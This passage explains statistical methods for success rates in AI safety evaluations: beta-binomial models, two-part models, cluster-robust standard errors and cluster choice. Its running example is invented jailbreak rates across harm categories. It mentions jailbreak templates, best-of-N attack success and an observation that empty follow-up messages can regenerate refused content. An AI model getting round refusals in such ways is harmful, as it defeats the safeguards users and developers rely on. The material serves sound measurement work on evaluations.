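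For example, if the beta distribution has mean 0.2 and precision 5, and u is 0.05, the probability of a value below 0 is 17% and the probability of a value above 1 is about four in a million. The same u can thus produce many zeros and almost no ones. As u shrinks to zero, the model becomes ordinary beta regression, and as u grows, it approaches a normal distribution cut off at 0 and 1. The data often provide little information about u, so XBX averages over an exponential distribution of u values and estimates the mean of that distribution.

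*Scale-Location-Truncated Beta Regression* (Kim, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025) stretches the beta distribution by only about a billionth and discards what lies outside the range from 0 to 1, instead of moving it to the boundaries. This makes the density finite at 0 and 1. The paper compares the two models with the inflated beta on simulated reading scores, using only data sets with at least one perfect score.

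| Model | Squared error, 20 children | Squared error, 400 children | Seconds per fit, 400 children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated beta | 0.0136 | 0.0161 | 0.05 |
| XBX | 0.0130 | 0.0159 | 0.84 |
| Zero-one-inflated beta | 0.0357 | 0.0415 | 229 |

The inflated model did badly because all the perfect scores were in the group without dyslexia, which left the part of the model that predicts boundary values with no finite best coefficient for dyslexia. Jailbreak data could easily have the same problem, for example if only one language model ever reaches a rate of 1. But the simulation drew its scores from a beta distribution, so the perfect scores had no separate cause for an inflated model to capture. On real data on student alcohol use, with 52 zeros in 1,340 rates, the inflated model had the smaller squared error (0.00097 against 0.00117).

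The truncated beta also has a weakness that doesn't show up in the squared errors: it still assigns probability zero to an exact zero. An exact zero enters the log-likelihood through the logarithm of the stretching constant, which is −20.7 for the 10⁻⁹ used here and would be −13.8 for 10⁻⁶. Kim and colleagues chose their constant to match one particular beta distribution closely, but it has much the same role as the constant in adjusted log-odds.

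On the real reading scores, XBX gave a p-value of 0.04 for the difference in the effect of IQ, and the truncated beta gave 0.32. The two models predict the scores about equally well, but the difference is significant at the 5% level only under XBX. Both models suit graded scores better than pass counts because neither uses the number of trials.

### The beta-binomial

The beta-binomial model keeps the denominators. It supposes that each cell draws its own success probability from a beta distribution, and that the n trials in the cell then succeed independently with that probability. Averaging the binomial formula over the beta distribution gives the probability of x successes,

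P(x) = C(n, x) B(x + a, n − x + b)/B(a, b),

where a = μκ, b = (1 − μ)κ and B(a, b) = Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b). The log-likelihood is the sum of log P(x) over the cells. The intraclass correlation is ρ = 1/(1 + κ), and the variance of the rate is the binomial variance times the usual design effect, 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

For a cell with no successes the formula reduces to

P(0) = b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1).

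Every factor is between 0 and 1, so a count of zero has a positive probability. If a and b are both 1, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each of the 21 possible counts from 20 trials has a probability of 1/21, or 4.8%. If the trials were instead independent with a common success probability of one half, the probability of 0 successes in 20 would be about one in a million.

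A maximum-likelihood fit to the safety update, with one mean for each version and a common κ, gives κ = 0.77 and ρ = 0.56. At these values the beta distribution is U-shaped, so most categories are either very hard or very easy to jailbreak. The fitted model predicts 5.8 zeros and 1.0 ones among the 16 cells, close to the five and two in the data, so no separate process is needed to explain the boundary values. Independent trials with the same rate in every category, 30% for one version and 20% for the other, would produce only 0.1 zeros on average.

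The fitted model can also make predictions for a single category. Category A had 0 successes in 20 trials after the update. Given this result, the model estimates a success rate of a/(a + b + 20), about 1%, and a 13% chance of at least one success in the next 20 prompts. The calculation assumes that new prompts are independent once the category's success rate is fixed, which may not hold if several prompts are rewordings of the same request.

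But the fitted means are 35% before the update and 26% after it, compared with observed averages of 30% and 20%. Unlike the fractional logit, the beta-binomial need not reproduce the observed averages, because its estimates also depend on how well a beta distribution fits the rest of the data. With 16 cells, a gap of this size could be due to chance. But if the true distribution is not a beta, some of the gap may remain no matter how many cells the analyst collects. The estimated fall of 9 points is close to the observed 10.

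### Fitting a beta distribution to raw rates

Some analysts calculate each rate first and then fit a beta distribution to the results. This treats the rates as exact, although a rate from 20 trials contains substantial sampling noise. If the true correlation ρ is 0.05, the raw rates vary as if ρ were 0.0975 (0.05 + 0.95/20), so a beta distribution that matches their variance nearly doubles the correlation. Rates of exactly zero also cause problems in fitting. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier method that sorts the rates into bins and chooses the beta distribution that best matches the number in each bin. This method can handle zeros but still ignores the sampling noise.

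Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fit the beta-binomial to the counts instead. They wanted to predict the share of harmful requests that would succeed at least once in many attempts. Under the beta-binomial, the share that never succeeds in N attempts is approximately

Γ(a + b)/Γ(b) × N^(−a)

when N is large. The decline depends on a, which describes how many requests have success probabilities close to zero. Their preferred estimator starts from the observed share S with a success in the first n attempts and uses the fitted distribution only for the extrapolation:

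predicted share = 1 − (1 − S)(n/N)^a.

If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and a is 0.2, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 75%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 requests in 12 combinations of attack, language model and judge. With 100 attempts per request, the prediction for 1,000 attempts was off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A baseline that put each raw rate into 1 − (1 − p)^1000 was off by 12.04 points. (That baseline uses no beta distribution, so the comparison doesn't measure the harm from fitting a beta to raw rates.)

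Much of the baseline's error must come from zeros. A request with a true success probability of 0.5% has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 attempts. The baseline then predicts that it will never succeed, although the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is over 99%. The beta-binomial allows a request with no observed successes to have a small but nonzero success probability. It can also combine requests with different numbers of attempts, because the likelihood for each count uses its own number of attempts.

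*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) takes a related approach to reasoning problems. It uses a separate model to predict the average success rate and a beta-binomial to describe the remaining variation between questions.

Predictions for more attempts than were observed depend on the assumed shape of the distribution. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that counts from n attempts per task determine only the first n moments of the distribution of success probabilities p, which are the averages of p, p², …, pⁿ. Data from more tasks don't determine any higher moments.

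A small version of their construction has two attempts per task. In one population of tasks, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the other, half the tasks have a probability of 21.1% and half have 78.9%. Both populations produce zero, one and two successes equally often, so two attempts per task could not distinguish them, however many tasks were sampled. After 20 attempts per task, 4.8% of the tasks in the first population would have no success, compared with 0.4% in the second.

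Singh and Singh also examined public data with 10,000 attempts at each mathematics or programming problem. They calculated how precisely 16 attempts per problem could determine the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts. In four case studies, the largest possible share was from 1.5 to more than 2,600 times the smallest. In the case study of school mathematics problems, the beta-binomial forecast was too low by a factor of at least 85 when they treated a problem's success probability as small but never exactly zero. The extrapolation that was accurate for Feng and colleagues' 12 combinations could therefore fail on another benchmark.

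### Two-part models that keep the counts

An evaluator may still suspect that some zeros have a separate cause. Oberhofer and Pfaffermayr (2014), in *Two-Part Models for Fractional Responses Defined as Ratios of Integers*, show how to test this when the number of trials is known. They mainly discuss an excess of ones, but the model works the same way for zeros. One part gives the probability of a zero as (1 − θ₁)^n. The other part describes the positive counts with a binomial distribution of success probability θ₂, rescaled to leave out zero. The overall mean is

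E(y) = θ₂ × [1 − (1 − θ₁)^n]/[1 − (1 − θ₂)^n].

Both θ₁ and θ₂ follow logistic curves. If their coefficients are equal, the fraction equals 1 and the model becomes an ordinary one-part model with mean θ₂, so the analyst can fit both parts and test whether the coefficients differ. The inflated beta doesn't allow this test, because no choice of its parameters turns it into a model in which zeros arise by chance.

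Suppose there are 100 categories with 20 prompts each, and the categories with at least one success have an average pass rate of 6.6%. θ₂ is then 3%. If 54 of the categories have no successes, θ₁ is also 3%, and the zeros need no separate explanation. If 80 have none, θ₁ is only 1.1%, which suggests that some other mechanism is adding zeros.

The binomial version of the test requires independent trials. If success probabilities vary between cells, the two-part binomial estimates are inconsistent and the test is invalid. Oberhofer and Pfaffermayr therefore also developed a version in which both parts use the beta-binomial. In their simulations, both versions rejected a true one-part model in about 5% of samples, the intended rate. The chance of detecting a real difference was lower when trials were correlated.

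| Groups | Trials per group | Correlation ρ | Index xβ of first part larger by | Wald test detects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | about 100 | 0 | 5% | 41% |
| 1,000 | about 200 | 0 | 5% | 79% |
| 1,000 | about 100 | 0.5 | 20% | 24% |
| 1,000 | about 100 | 0.5 | 40% | 63% |

With a thousand groups and a correlation of 0.5, the test failed to detect a 20% difference three times out of four. An evaluator with 16 cells can expect it to detect only a very large excess of zeros.

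Oberhofer and Pfaffermayr applied the models to the 4,734 pension plans in Papke and Wooldridge's data, and every test rejected the one-part model. This is partly because firms with no other pension plan were more likely to have full participation, but had lower rates than other firms when participation was not full. A one-part model has a single coefficient for having no other plan, so it can't represent both patterns.

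The choice of model affected the average predictions much less. For a typical firm, the fractional logit and the two-part beta-binomial predicted similar participation rates at every match rate from 0 to 1, with overlapping 95% intervals. The two-part model is useful for questions about full participation itself. In an evaluation, the equivalent question would be how many categories have no successful jailbreaks.

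The beta-binomial estimates of ρ were between 0.35 and 0.41, while the squared residuals of the fractional logit imply about 0.21 with the same predictors. If the one-part beta-binomial were correct, the two methods should agree closely in such a large sample. The beta-binomial estimates may be higher because that model has to fit the many exact ones as well as the overall spread.

### How the models compare in small samples

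Ferrari and Comelli simulated counts from small experiments to compare several of these approaches. They generated each subject's success probability by adding a normally distributed shift to the logit. The logistic mixed model includes such a shift, so it had the correct form. The beta-binomial model's form was slightly wrong, and those of the linear and Poisson models were more so. The table gives the percentage of simulated experiments in which a treatment with no effect was significant at the 5% level, under strong variation between subjects.

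| Model | 16 subjects, 8 trials | 16 subjects, 30 trials | 32 subjects, 30 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5.5 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| Mixed, penalized quasi-likelihood | 6.3 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| Mixed, Laplace approximation | 13.0 | 9.0 | 6.4 |
| Beta-binomial | 8.7 | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| Poisson | 13.8 | 41.1 | 41.8 |
| Poisson, robust standard errors | 7.6 | 7.6 | 5.6 |

The two mixed-model rows use different approximations to the same likelihood, which has no closed formula. The Laplace version usually detected real effects best, and the beta-binomial was consistently better than the linear model. Part of this advantage comes from their higher false positive rates, since a test that rejects the null hypothesis too often also detects more real effects. With 24 subjects and 30 trials each, the linear model was almost as good.

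Ferrari and Comelli conclude that linear regression is acceptable for testing whether an effect exists. They recommend trying the mixed model first, and the beta-binomial if the mixed model's fitting algorithm fails to converge. For an evaluation with 16 independent cells, the false positives are a reason for caution about both models. The Laplace version's false positive rate was not close to 5%, even though it uses the right kind of distribution, because the usual tests rely on large-sample approximations.

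One of their real experiments shows how much the choice of method can matter. Seventeen rats, in three groups, each had 30 chances to escape a mild shock. Every method gave a p-value of at most 0.006 for the difference in escape rate between stressed rats and controls. For stressed rats treated with an antidepressant, the beta-binomial gave a p-value of 0.08, the linear model 0.13 and the Laplace mixed model 0.20. Only the ordinary Poisson regression gave a significant result, with a p-value of 0.009.

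### When the distribution is wrong

Using the correct distribution also makes the estimated mean more precise, but often only slightly. If true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the analyst could measure each one exactly, maximum likelihood with a beta distribution would estimate the mean with a variance 9% lower than that of the plain average. This gain is small for an evaluator who only needs an average effect, and the Bernoulli quasi-likelihood is nearly as precise without assuming that the rates follow a beta distribution.

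A wrong distribution can do much more damage, especially when the analyst uses it to infer something the data don't show directly. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven language models to judge whether each of 250 answers was correct, ten times under three different prompts, and tried to estimate the models' error rates from these judgments alone. A standard method treats the number of times a model accepts an answer as binomial, with one acceptance probability for correct answers and another for incorrect ones.

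The ratings of an answer were far from independent. On the part of the benchmark where about half the answers were correct, the intraclass correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings carried less information than two independent ones. In all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and data set, the binomial method's 95% interval for the false acceptance rate missed the value based on human labels, and the method underestimated the total error rate.

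The bias may arise because the binomial model treats consistent errors as evidence of correct judgments. If a judge accepts a wrong answer ten times out of ten, ten independent mistakes are very unlikely under the model, so it assigns a high probability to the answer being correct. Robust standard errors would not help, because the estimate itself is wrong.

Zhang and Martinez replaced each binomial with a beta-binomial, which allows a judge to be consistently wrong about a particular answer. On the balanced part of the benchmark, 90% of the nominal 95% intervals then contained the true values for the false acceptance rate and the share of correct answers. The extra parameter requires more ratings per answer. Three are enough to determine the error rates when the ratings are independent. If the ratings have an unknown correlation, four can leave two solutions that fit equally well, and five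 are enough in almost every case.

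## Clustered prompts and the standard error

Prompts in a safety test can overlap much like the repeated ratings that Zhang and Martinez collected from their judges. The dispersion φ and the beta-binomial both allow for this overlap but assume that all trials in a cell are equally correlated. A cluster-robust standard error makes no assumption about how trials in a group are related. The analyst only has to decide which trials belong together, but in the invented data that decision can change the standard error of one rate by a factor of five.

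### What makes outcomes dependent

The simplest source of dependence is running the same prompt several times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, an early source of the advice to cluster in AI evaluation, splits the variance of an average score over n questions with K samples each into two parts:

[Var(x) + E(σ²)/K]/n.

With n prompts and K samples of each, the squared standard error of the mean score is (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K)/n, where x is a prompt's expected score and σ² is the variance of a single answer to it. Increasing K shrinks only the second term. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Var(x) is 1/12 and the average of σ² is 1/6, so 100 prompts with ten samples each give a standard error of √(0.1/100) = 0.032. Treating the results as 1,000 independent trials would give 0.016, half the correct value.

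The sampling temperature controls how random the output is, and setting it to zero would remove the second part. Miller advises against this because it can increase Var(x). In a true-or-false test with evenly spread probabilities, every question would always pass or always fail, and Var(x) would triple to 1/4.

Results on rewordings of the same base request are also dependent. A model that detects a request for malware in one phrasing will probably detect it in the next, so four wordings provide less information than four separate requests. The same applies to translations. For example, the 2,500 questions in MGSM, a test of school mathematics, are 250 problems in ten languages.

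Many jailbreaks put any request inside a fixed template, such as the layered science fiction of DeepInception. If a developer trains the model to recognise the template, all the requests inside it are likely to fail together. Testing fifty requests in one template therefore measures that template well but provides very little information about others. The template groups also share base requests, because evaluators usually put the same request into several templates.

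Some test writers build matched sets, in which the prompts differ in only one detail. A set might contain a dangerous request and a harmless one with similar vocabulary. Reading tests group prompts more loosely, by asking several questions about one passage. Prompts in a set share a topic and often a level of difficulty, so their outcomes tend to be correlated. This makes an overall average less precise but makes comparisons within a set more precise, because the shared effects cancel out.

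Finally, a conversation can produce several scored answers. In Timoneda, scripted users ask a political question and then press twice for a direct answer, which gives three answers per conversation. The system's earlier answers are part of the input for the next one, so the 150 answers from 50 conversations are not independent.

### Summing within clusters

The robust variance for the fractional logit was A⁻¹BA⁻¹, where B adds up the squared contribution of each observation to the estimating equation. The cluster-robust version leaves the coefficients and A unchanged and replaces B. The calculation has four steps:

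1. For every trial, multiply the predictors by the residual, which gives the score contribution x′(y − G).
2. Add up the contributions within each cluster g to get a total, S_g.
3. Take the outer product S_g S_g′, which multiplies every entry of the total by every other entry. With a single coefficient, this is just the square of the total.
4. Add up the outer products over all clusters to get B, and compute A⁻¹BA⁻¹ as before.

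The formula allows for dependence by adding the residuals within each cluster before squaring. The square of a + b is a² + b² + 2ab, so the squared total includes the product of every pair of residuals in the cluster. If two wordings tend to succeed together, their residuals usually have the same sign, so their product is positive and increases the variance, whereas the product is usually negative and reduces the variance if one tends to succeed when the other fails. The formula leaves out products between different clusters because it assumes they average zero.

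Software usually also multiplies the variance by J/(J − 1), where J is the number of clusters, because the fitted model makes the totals a little too small. This has almost no effect with hundreds of clusters, but with five it raises the variance by a quarter.

Category E had 8 successes in 20 trials before the safety update. The 20 prompts are five base requests in four wordings each, and the invented data don't record which prompts succeeded. One possibility is that two requests succeeded in all four wordings and the other three in none. At a rate of 0.40, each request has 1.6 expected successes, so its cluster total is its number of successes minus 1.6. The table compares this case with one in which the successes are spread as evenly as possible across requests.

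| | All or nothing | Evenly spread |
|---|---|---|
| Successes per request | 4, 4, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 |
| Cluster totals | 2.4, 2.4, −1.6, −1.6, −1.6 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, −0.6, −0.6 |
| Sum of squared totals | 19.2 | 1.2 |
| Multiplied by 5/4 | 24 | 1.5 |
| Standard error of the rate | √24/20 = 0.245 | √1.5/20 = 0.061 |

The formula for independent trials gives √(0.40 × 0.60/20) = 0.110 in both cases, because it uses only the total of 8. In the first case, this is less than half the cluster-robust value because the four wordings of each request were perfectly correlated, so the test contained five independent observations rather than 20.

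The second standard error, 0.061, is less trustworthy. If the 8 successes had fallen on the 20 prompts at random, they would have been spread this evenly 27% of the time, so the negative correlation may well be due to chance. The first pattern would occur by chance about once in 12,600 times. An analyst with the second pattern would be wise not to claim more precision than independent trials would give.

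A regular pattern in the wordings could also spread successes evenly across requests. Suppose every request appears once as a plain question, once in slang, once as fiction and once in translation, and the model always complies with the last two. Every request then has exactly two successes, so the deviations from the mean sum to zero within each cluster, and the standard error is zero. The result would be quite certain for new requests in these four styles, but clustering by request doesn't account for how results might differ in a fifth style.

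Clustering also lowers the standard error in some published results. Timoneda tested whether refusals depend on the user's political identity, first with standard errors that treated all answers as independent, then with standard errors clustered by conversation. The main results held, but the p-value of the coefficient for DeepSeek's refusals about Catalan independence fell from 0.069 to 0.006. Timoneda's reason for clustering was that answers in the same conversation resemble each other. For this coefficient, however, the answers must have tended to differ, because identity is fixed within a conversation and positive correlation would have raised the standard error. The change in p-value implies a correlation of roughly −0.3. This could happen if the system often refuses at first and answers when pressed, or the reverse.

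### Generalized estimating equations

The cluster-robust variance for this kind of regression comes from medical statistics. Liang and Zeger (1986), in *Longitudinal data analysis using generalized linear models*, wanted to analyse studies that measure the same person repeatedly, such as one that records children's respiratory disease every three months for 18 months. Few full probability distributions were available for correlated outcomes of this type, so they extended Wedderburn's quasi-likelihood to whole clusters. Their generalized estimating equation is

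Σ D′V⁻¹(y − μ) = 0,

where the sum runs over the clusters. Here y and μ are lists of a cluster's outcomes and their means, D contains the derivatives of the means with respect to the coefficients, and V is the covariance matrix that the analyst assumes. If every cluster has one trial, this is the quasi-score from before.

The analyst builds V from the variance function and a "working" correlation matrix. The analyst might assume that all trials in a cluster are equally correlated, or that only neighbouring trials are correlated. Setting all the correlations to zero gives the ordinary estimating equation Σ x′(y − G) = 0. A fractional logit or logistic regression with cluster-robust standard errors is therefore a generalized estimating equation with an independence working correlation.

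Liang and Zeger proved that the coefficients and their standard errors are consistent even if the working correlation is wrong, provided the model for the mean is correct, the clusters are independent and the number of clusters grows. If the working correlation is wrong, missing outcomes must also be missing completely at random. An evaluation that discards responses on which its judges disagree could violate this condition, since judges may disagree more often about borderline refusals.

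A good working correlation can still improve precision. For a correlation of 0.7, Liang and Zeger calculated the efficiency of assuming independence relative to using the correct correlation structure. It was 99% with ten equally correlated observations in every cluster, 82% when cluster sizes varied from one to eight, and 74% when only neighbouring observations were directly correlated. Assuming the wrong kind of correlation can be much worse than assuming independence. Efficiency dropped to 23% when all observations were equally correlated but the analyst assumed that only neighbours were directly correlated.

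A suite with the same number of wordings for every request is close to the 99% case, so the independence version seems a sensible default. When group sizes vary a lot, assuming equal correlations gives less weight to each trial in a large group, as in the seed experiment. This can move the result from the rate for the average prompt towards the rate for the average request.

### How large the correction is on benchmarks

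Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM repeats each problem in several languages. The last column of the table gives the intraclass correlation that would produce the ratio if all groups were the same size.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Independent | Clustered | Ratio | Implied ρ |
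|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 points | 1.34 points | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 0.1 |

A ratio of 3.05 means a design effect of 9.3, so the 9,622 DROP questions were about as informative as 1,030 independent ones. Only DROP has a ratio above 3. RACE-H has just over three questions per passage, and a model that gets one right is only slightly more likely to get another on the same passage right, so clustering has little effect on the standard error there.

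Later work often repeats the threefold figure without this context. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, connects it with repeated sampling of the same question, but Miller's figure comes from different questions about the same passage. The software Chandrahas describes handles both cases. Its bootstrap redraws the data many times, in whole clusters instead of single outcomes, and measures how much the result varies.

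None of the three benchmarks is a safety test, so the ratios can't be carried over to jailbreak suites. Miller's formula also leaves out the factor J/(J − 1). The omission is harmless with 250 groups or more, but for the all-or-nothing pattern in category E the formula would give a standard error of 0.221 instead of 0.245.

### Choosing the cluster level

Each prompt in the invented suite belongs to a base request, and each base request belongs to a category. Outcomes are probably correlated at both levels, so correlation alone isn't enough to decide which level to cluster by. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2023) discuss the same problem in economics in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* They ask why researchers cluster by state but not by gender, although people of the same gender may also have correlated outcomes.

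Abadie and colleagues say that the right level of clustering depends on how the researchers sampled the units and how they assigned the treatment. Suppose researchers estimate a country's average income from a random sample of its residents, drawing each person separately. The ordinary standard error is correct, even though incomes are correlated within regions and clustering by region would give a larger one. If the researchers had first drawn a few regions and then sampled residents only from those, they would need to cluster by region, because a different draw of regions could have given a different average.

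The data can't show which of these happened, because a sample contains no information about whether other clusters exist outside it. The analyst has to know how the sample was made.

For the 30% success rate before the safety update, three accounts of the sampling lead to three standard errors.

| How the prompts were chosen | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The eight categories are the whole taxonomy, with 20 independent prompts in each | √[Σ p(1 − p)/20]/8 | 0.025 |
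| 160 independent prompts came from one pool | √(0.30 × 0.70/160) | 0.036 |
| The eight categories are a sample from many | 0.354/√8 | 0.125 |

In the first row, p is the rate in each category. The differences between categories add no uncertainty, because any repeat of the test would include the same eight categories. In the second row, the mix of categories could vary from one sample to the next, which adds some uncertainty. In the third row, each category counts as one observation, and 0.354 is the standard deviation of the eight rates. The first standard error gives a 95% interval from 25% to 35%. The third gives an interval from almost 0% to 60%, using the larger critical value appropriate for eight observations.

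The developer wrote 20 prompts for each category in its own policy, so the first row is the closest match, but it needs two corrections. The variance formula returns zero for categories A, B and G, which makes the standard error of 0.025 a little too small. More importantly, the prompts within a category are not independent, because each group of four contains different wordings of the same request. The standard error should therefore be clustered by base request, with the categories held fixed. If the four wordings of a request always had the same outcome, the design effect would be 4 and the standard error would double to 0.050.

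The value of 0.125 would suit a claim about kinds of harm that the developer never tested, but only if the eight categories resembled a random draw from all possible ones, and developers choose their categories deliberately. Miller assumes that benchmark questions come from an unseen, infinite population. This assumption is reasonable for prompts, since a writer could always produce more, but it is harder to defend for a fixed list of policy categories.

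Clustering too broadly can make the standard error much too large. Abadie and colleagues estimated the association between attending college and earnings for 2.6 million Americans in the 2000 census. The ordinary robust standard error was 0.0012, and clustering by state raised it to 0.0269. The association differs between states, and the cluster formula uses these differences to estimate how much states outside the data might vary. But the data already included every state, along with the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. A formula corrected for this gave 0.0035.

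The excess in the cluster-robust variance grows with the share of all clusters that are sampled and with how much the effect varies between them. The excess disappears if the effect is the same in every cluster or if the sample contains only a few of many clusters. In a simulation in the 2017 version of the paper, Abadie and colleagues gave a treatment an effect of +1 in half of 100 clusters and −1 in the other half. They assigned the treatment to individuals by coin flip and drew a random sample of individuals. Over 10,000 repetitions, the ordinary robust intervals were accurate and the clustered ones were much too wide, although the residuals were almost uncorrelated within clusters.

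Treatment assignment can require clustering even when the sampling doesn't. If researchers give a treatment to whole groups, the members of a group are not separate tests of it. In another analysis of the census data, the predictor was whether at least 55% of a state's residents had attended college, which is the same for everyone in the state. Clustering raised the standard error from 0.0012 to 0.0312. Economists have routinely clustered in such cases since the late 1980s.

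The same rule applies to AI evaluations. Timoneda assigned a political identity to a whole conversation, so the conversation is the right cluster for the effect of identity. An evaluator who tests one system prompt on four harm categories and another on the other four has assigned the treatment by category and has only eight units, however many prompts each category contains. In the safety update, every prompt ran on both versions, so the assignment is not clustered.

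### When users are the clusters

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studies how people react when a chatbot refuses a request, and some of the study's conclusions depend on the choice of cluster. The outcome is whether the user sends another message, not a refusal rate, but the statistical problem is the same. The data are public logs of conversations with 15 language models. The same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, and the study compares what users did next, adjusting for the content of the prompt.

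For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a refusal appeared to raise the chance of another message by 8.2 percentage points. The estimate comes from 29,936 conversations with 10,130 users, and its 95% interval depends heavily on how the conversations are clustered.

| Clusters | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|
| None (independent conversations) | 6.0 to 10.3 |
| Groups of near-duplicate prompts | 0.3 to 16.0 |
| Users | −5.9 to 22.2 |

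Clustering by user made the standard error 6.55 times as large. The effect is significant with the first two methods but not with the third. By Abadie and colleagues' argument, clustering by user is the better choice if the aim is to predict how other people would react, because the log contains only some users. Kireyev also recommends clustering by user wherever the data identify users.

The increase is surprisingly large, because the average user contributed only three conversations. A standard error 6.55 times as large means a variance 43 times as large. Clustering can't multiply the variance by more than the number of conversations in the largest cluster, so at least one user must have contributed 43 or more. A few very active users probably had a large influence on the result. Repeat users alone don't cause such a large increase. The GPT-4.1 mini data had an average of 20 conversations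 per user, but clustering only widened the interval from (−0.6, 0.2) to (−0.7, 0.3).

The apparent positive effect in the GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations came largely from persistent users trying again. After a refusal, 41% of users' next messages were empty. An empty message makes the model generate a new response, which often contained the content it had refused. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, the estimate shrank to 1.9 points, with an interval from −3.5 to 7.3. Clustering the standard errors would not have revealed this on its own, because it leaves the estimate unchanged.

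Across the 13 combinations of model and data set with enough data, treating conversations as independent gave nine significant negative effects, one significant positive effect and three that were not significant. Clustering left seven significant negative effects and six that were not significant. One of the three effects that lost significance, for Koala-13b, had an interval that ended just below zero even before clustering. Its data set has no user identifiers, so Kireyev could only cluster by near-duplicate prompts. The largest negative effect was for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, where a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 17.4 percentage points. Clustering widened that interval from (−21.5, −13.3) to (−28.3, −6.5), but it stayed well below zero.

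### The safety update, paired by category

Clustering can make a comparison more precise when each cluster contains both of the things being compared, as every category does in the safety update. If the analyst treats the eight categories as a sample from many, the standard error is 0.125 for the first average and 0.121 for the second. If the two averages came from independent samples of categories, the standard error of their difference would be √(0.125² + 0.121²) = 0.174, and sampling error alone could easily produce the 10-point fall.

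Miller recommends using the correlation r between the two sets of scores when two models answer the same questions:

SE² = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r SE₁SE₂.

Accounting for the correlation of 0.94 between the two sets of category rates reduces the standard error from 0.174 to 0.042. Calculating it directly from the eight changes, which are 0, 0, −10, −20, −20, −30, 0 and 0 points, gives the same result. Their mean is −10 and their standard deviation is 12.0, so the standard error is 12.0/√8 = 4.2 points.

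This result requires no special procedure. For the difference between the two periods, clustering the standard errors by category adds each category's residuals from before and after the update with opposite signs, so the part they share cancels.

The t-statistic is −10/4.2 = −2.37. With eight categories there are 7 degrees of freedom, so the threshold is 2.365 instead of 1.96. The 95% interval runs from −19.99 to −0.01 points, so the result is barely significant. Treating all the trials as independent gave a larger standard error (4.8 points) but a smaller p-value (0.038 compared with 0.050), because it used the lower threshold for large samples.

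The result changes on the log-odds scale, where the update coefficient is not significant. Clustering by category leaves the coefficient at −0.539 but reduces its standard error from 0.899, the value when the 16 cells are treated as independent, to 0.279. The t-statistic is −1.93, and the odds ratio is 0.58, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.13.

Both tests use the same data and clusters, and they test the same hypothesis, because the coefficient is zero exactly when the two average rates are equal. Their results differ because the logit scale multiplies deviations from the two averages by different factors. Each factor is the logit's slope, 1/[p(1 − p)], which is 4.76 at 30% and 6.25 at 20%. In percentage points, category G's deviations from the two averages are 70 and 80, which nearly cancel when subtracted, leaving 10. On the logit scale they become 0.70 × 4.76 = 3.33 and 0.80 × 6.25 = 5.00,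 leaving 1.67, which is large compared with the differences for the other categories.

The next table gives each category's share of the sum of squared cluster totals.

| Category | Change | Share, percentage points | Share, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 20% | 1% |
| C | −10 | 0% | 2% |
| D | −20 | 10% | 11% |
| E | −20 | 10% | 5% |
| F | −30 | 40% | 15% |
| G | 0 | 10% | 64% |
| H | 0 | 10% | 1% |

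Category G never changed, but it accounts for nearly two thirds of the variance of the log-odds coefficient. Without G, the average rates would be 20% and 8.6%. The fall in the average rate would grow only from 10 to 11.4 points, but the coefficient would go from −0.539 to −0.981. If the categories are a sample, another sample might contain no category like G, or two of them, so the coefficient would vary a great deal between samples.

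The average effect in percentage points is the better summary here, because it is what the developer asked about and it depends less on category G. The fractional logit with clustering by category gives the same 4.2 points. But an analyst should choose the scale before seeing the results. A finding that is significant on one reasonable scale but not on another is borderline.

The analysis so far treats the categories as a sample. If they are the developer's whole taxonomy, the standard error of 4.2 points has the same fault as clustering by state in the census data: it includes real differences between the categories' effects, which range from no change in A to −30 points in F, as uncertainty about the average. With the categories fixed and all trials independent, the standard error is 3.1 points, and the fall is 3.2 standard errors from zero. If the four wordings of each request always succeeded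 or failed together, and running the same prompts on both versions did not improve precision, the standard error would be 6.3 points, and the fall would be 1.6 standard errors from zero.

The true figure depends on how the successes are spread across the 40 base requests, which the category totals don't show. Readers could calculate it if developers published results for each base request.

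## Few clusters, and prompts crossed with models

Even with results for each base request, readers could not safely use the normal threshold of 1.96 with a clustered standard error. The cluster-robust formula relies on having many clusters, but category E has only five base requests and the whole safety test has eight categories.

With few clusters, the standard error tends to be too small, because each cluster pulls the fitted rate towards itself and so reduces its own deviation from that rate. The standard error also varies a lot from sample to sample. When the clusters happen to agree, it can be so small that an unremarkable estimate looks highly significant.

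For J clusters of equal size, multiplying the estimated variance by J/(J − 1) corrects its downward bias. The standard error still varies from sample to sample, and Student's t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom allows for this by raising the threshold for significance. The last column of the table gives the share of true null hypotheses that an analyst would reject by using 1.96 instead of the t threshold.

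| Clusters | 5% threshold from the t distribution | False positives with 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.18 | 14.5% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 12.2% |
| 8 | 2.36 | 9.1% |
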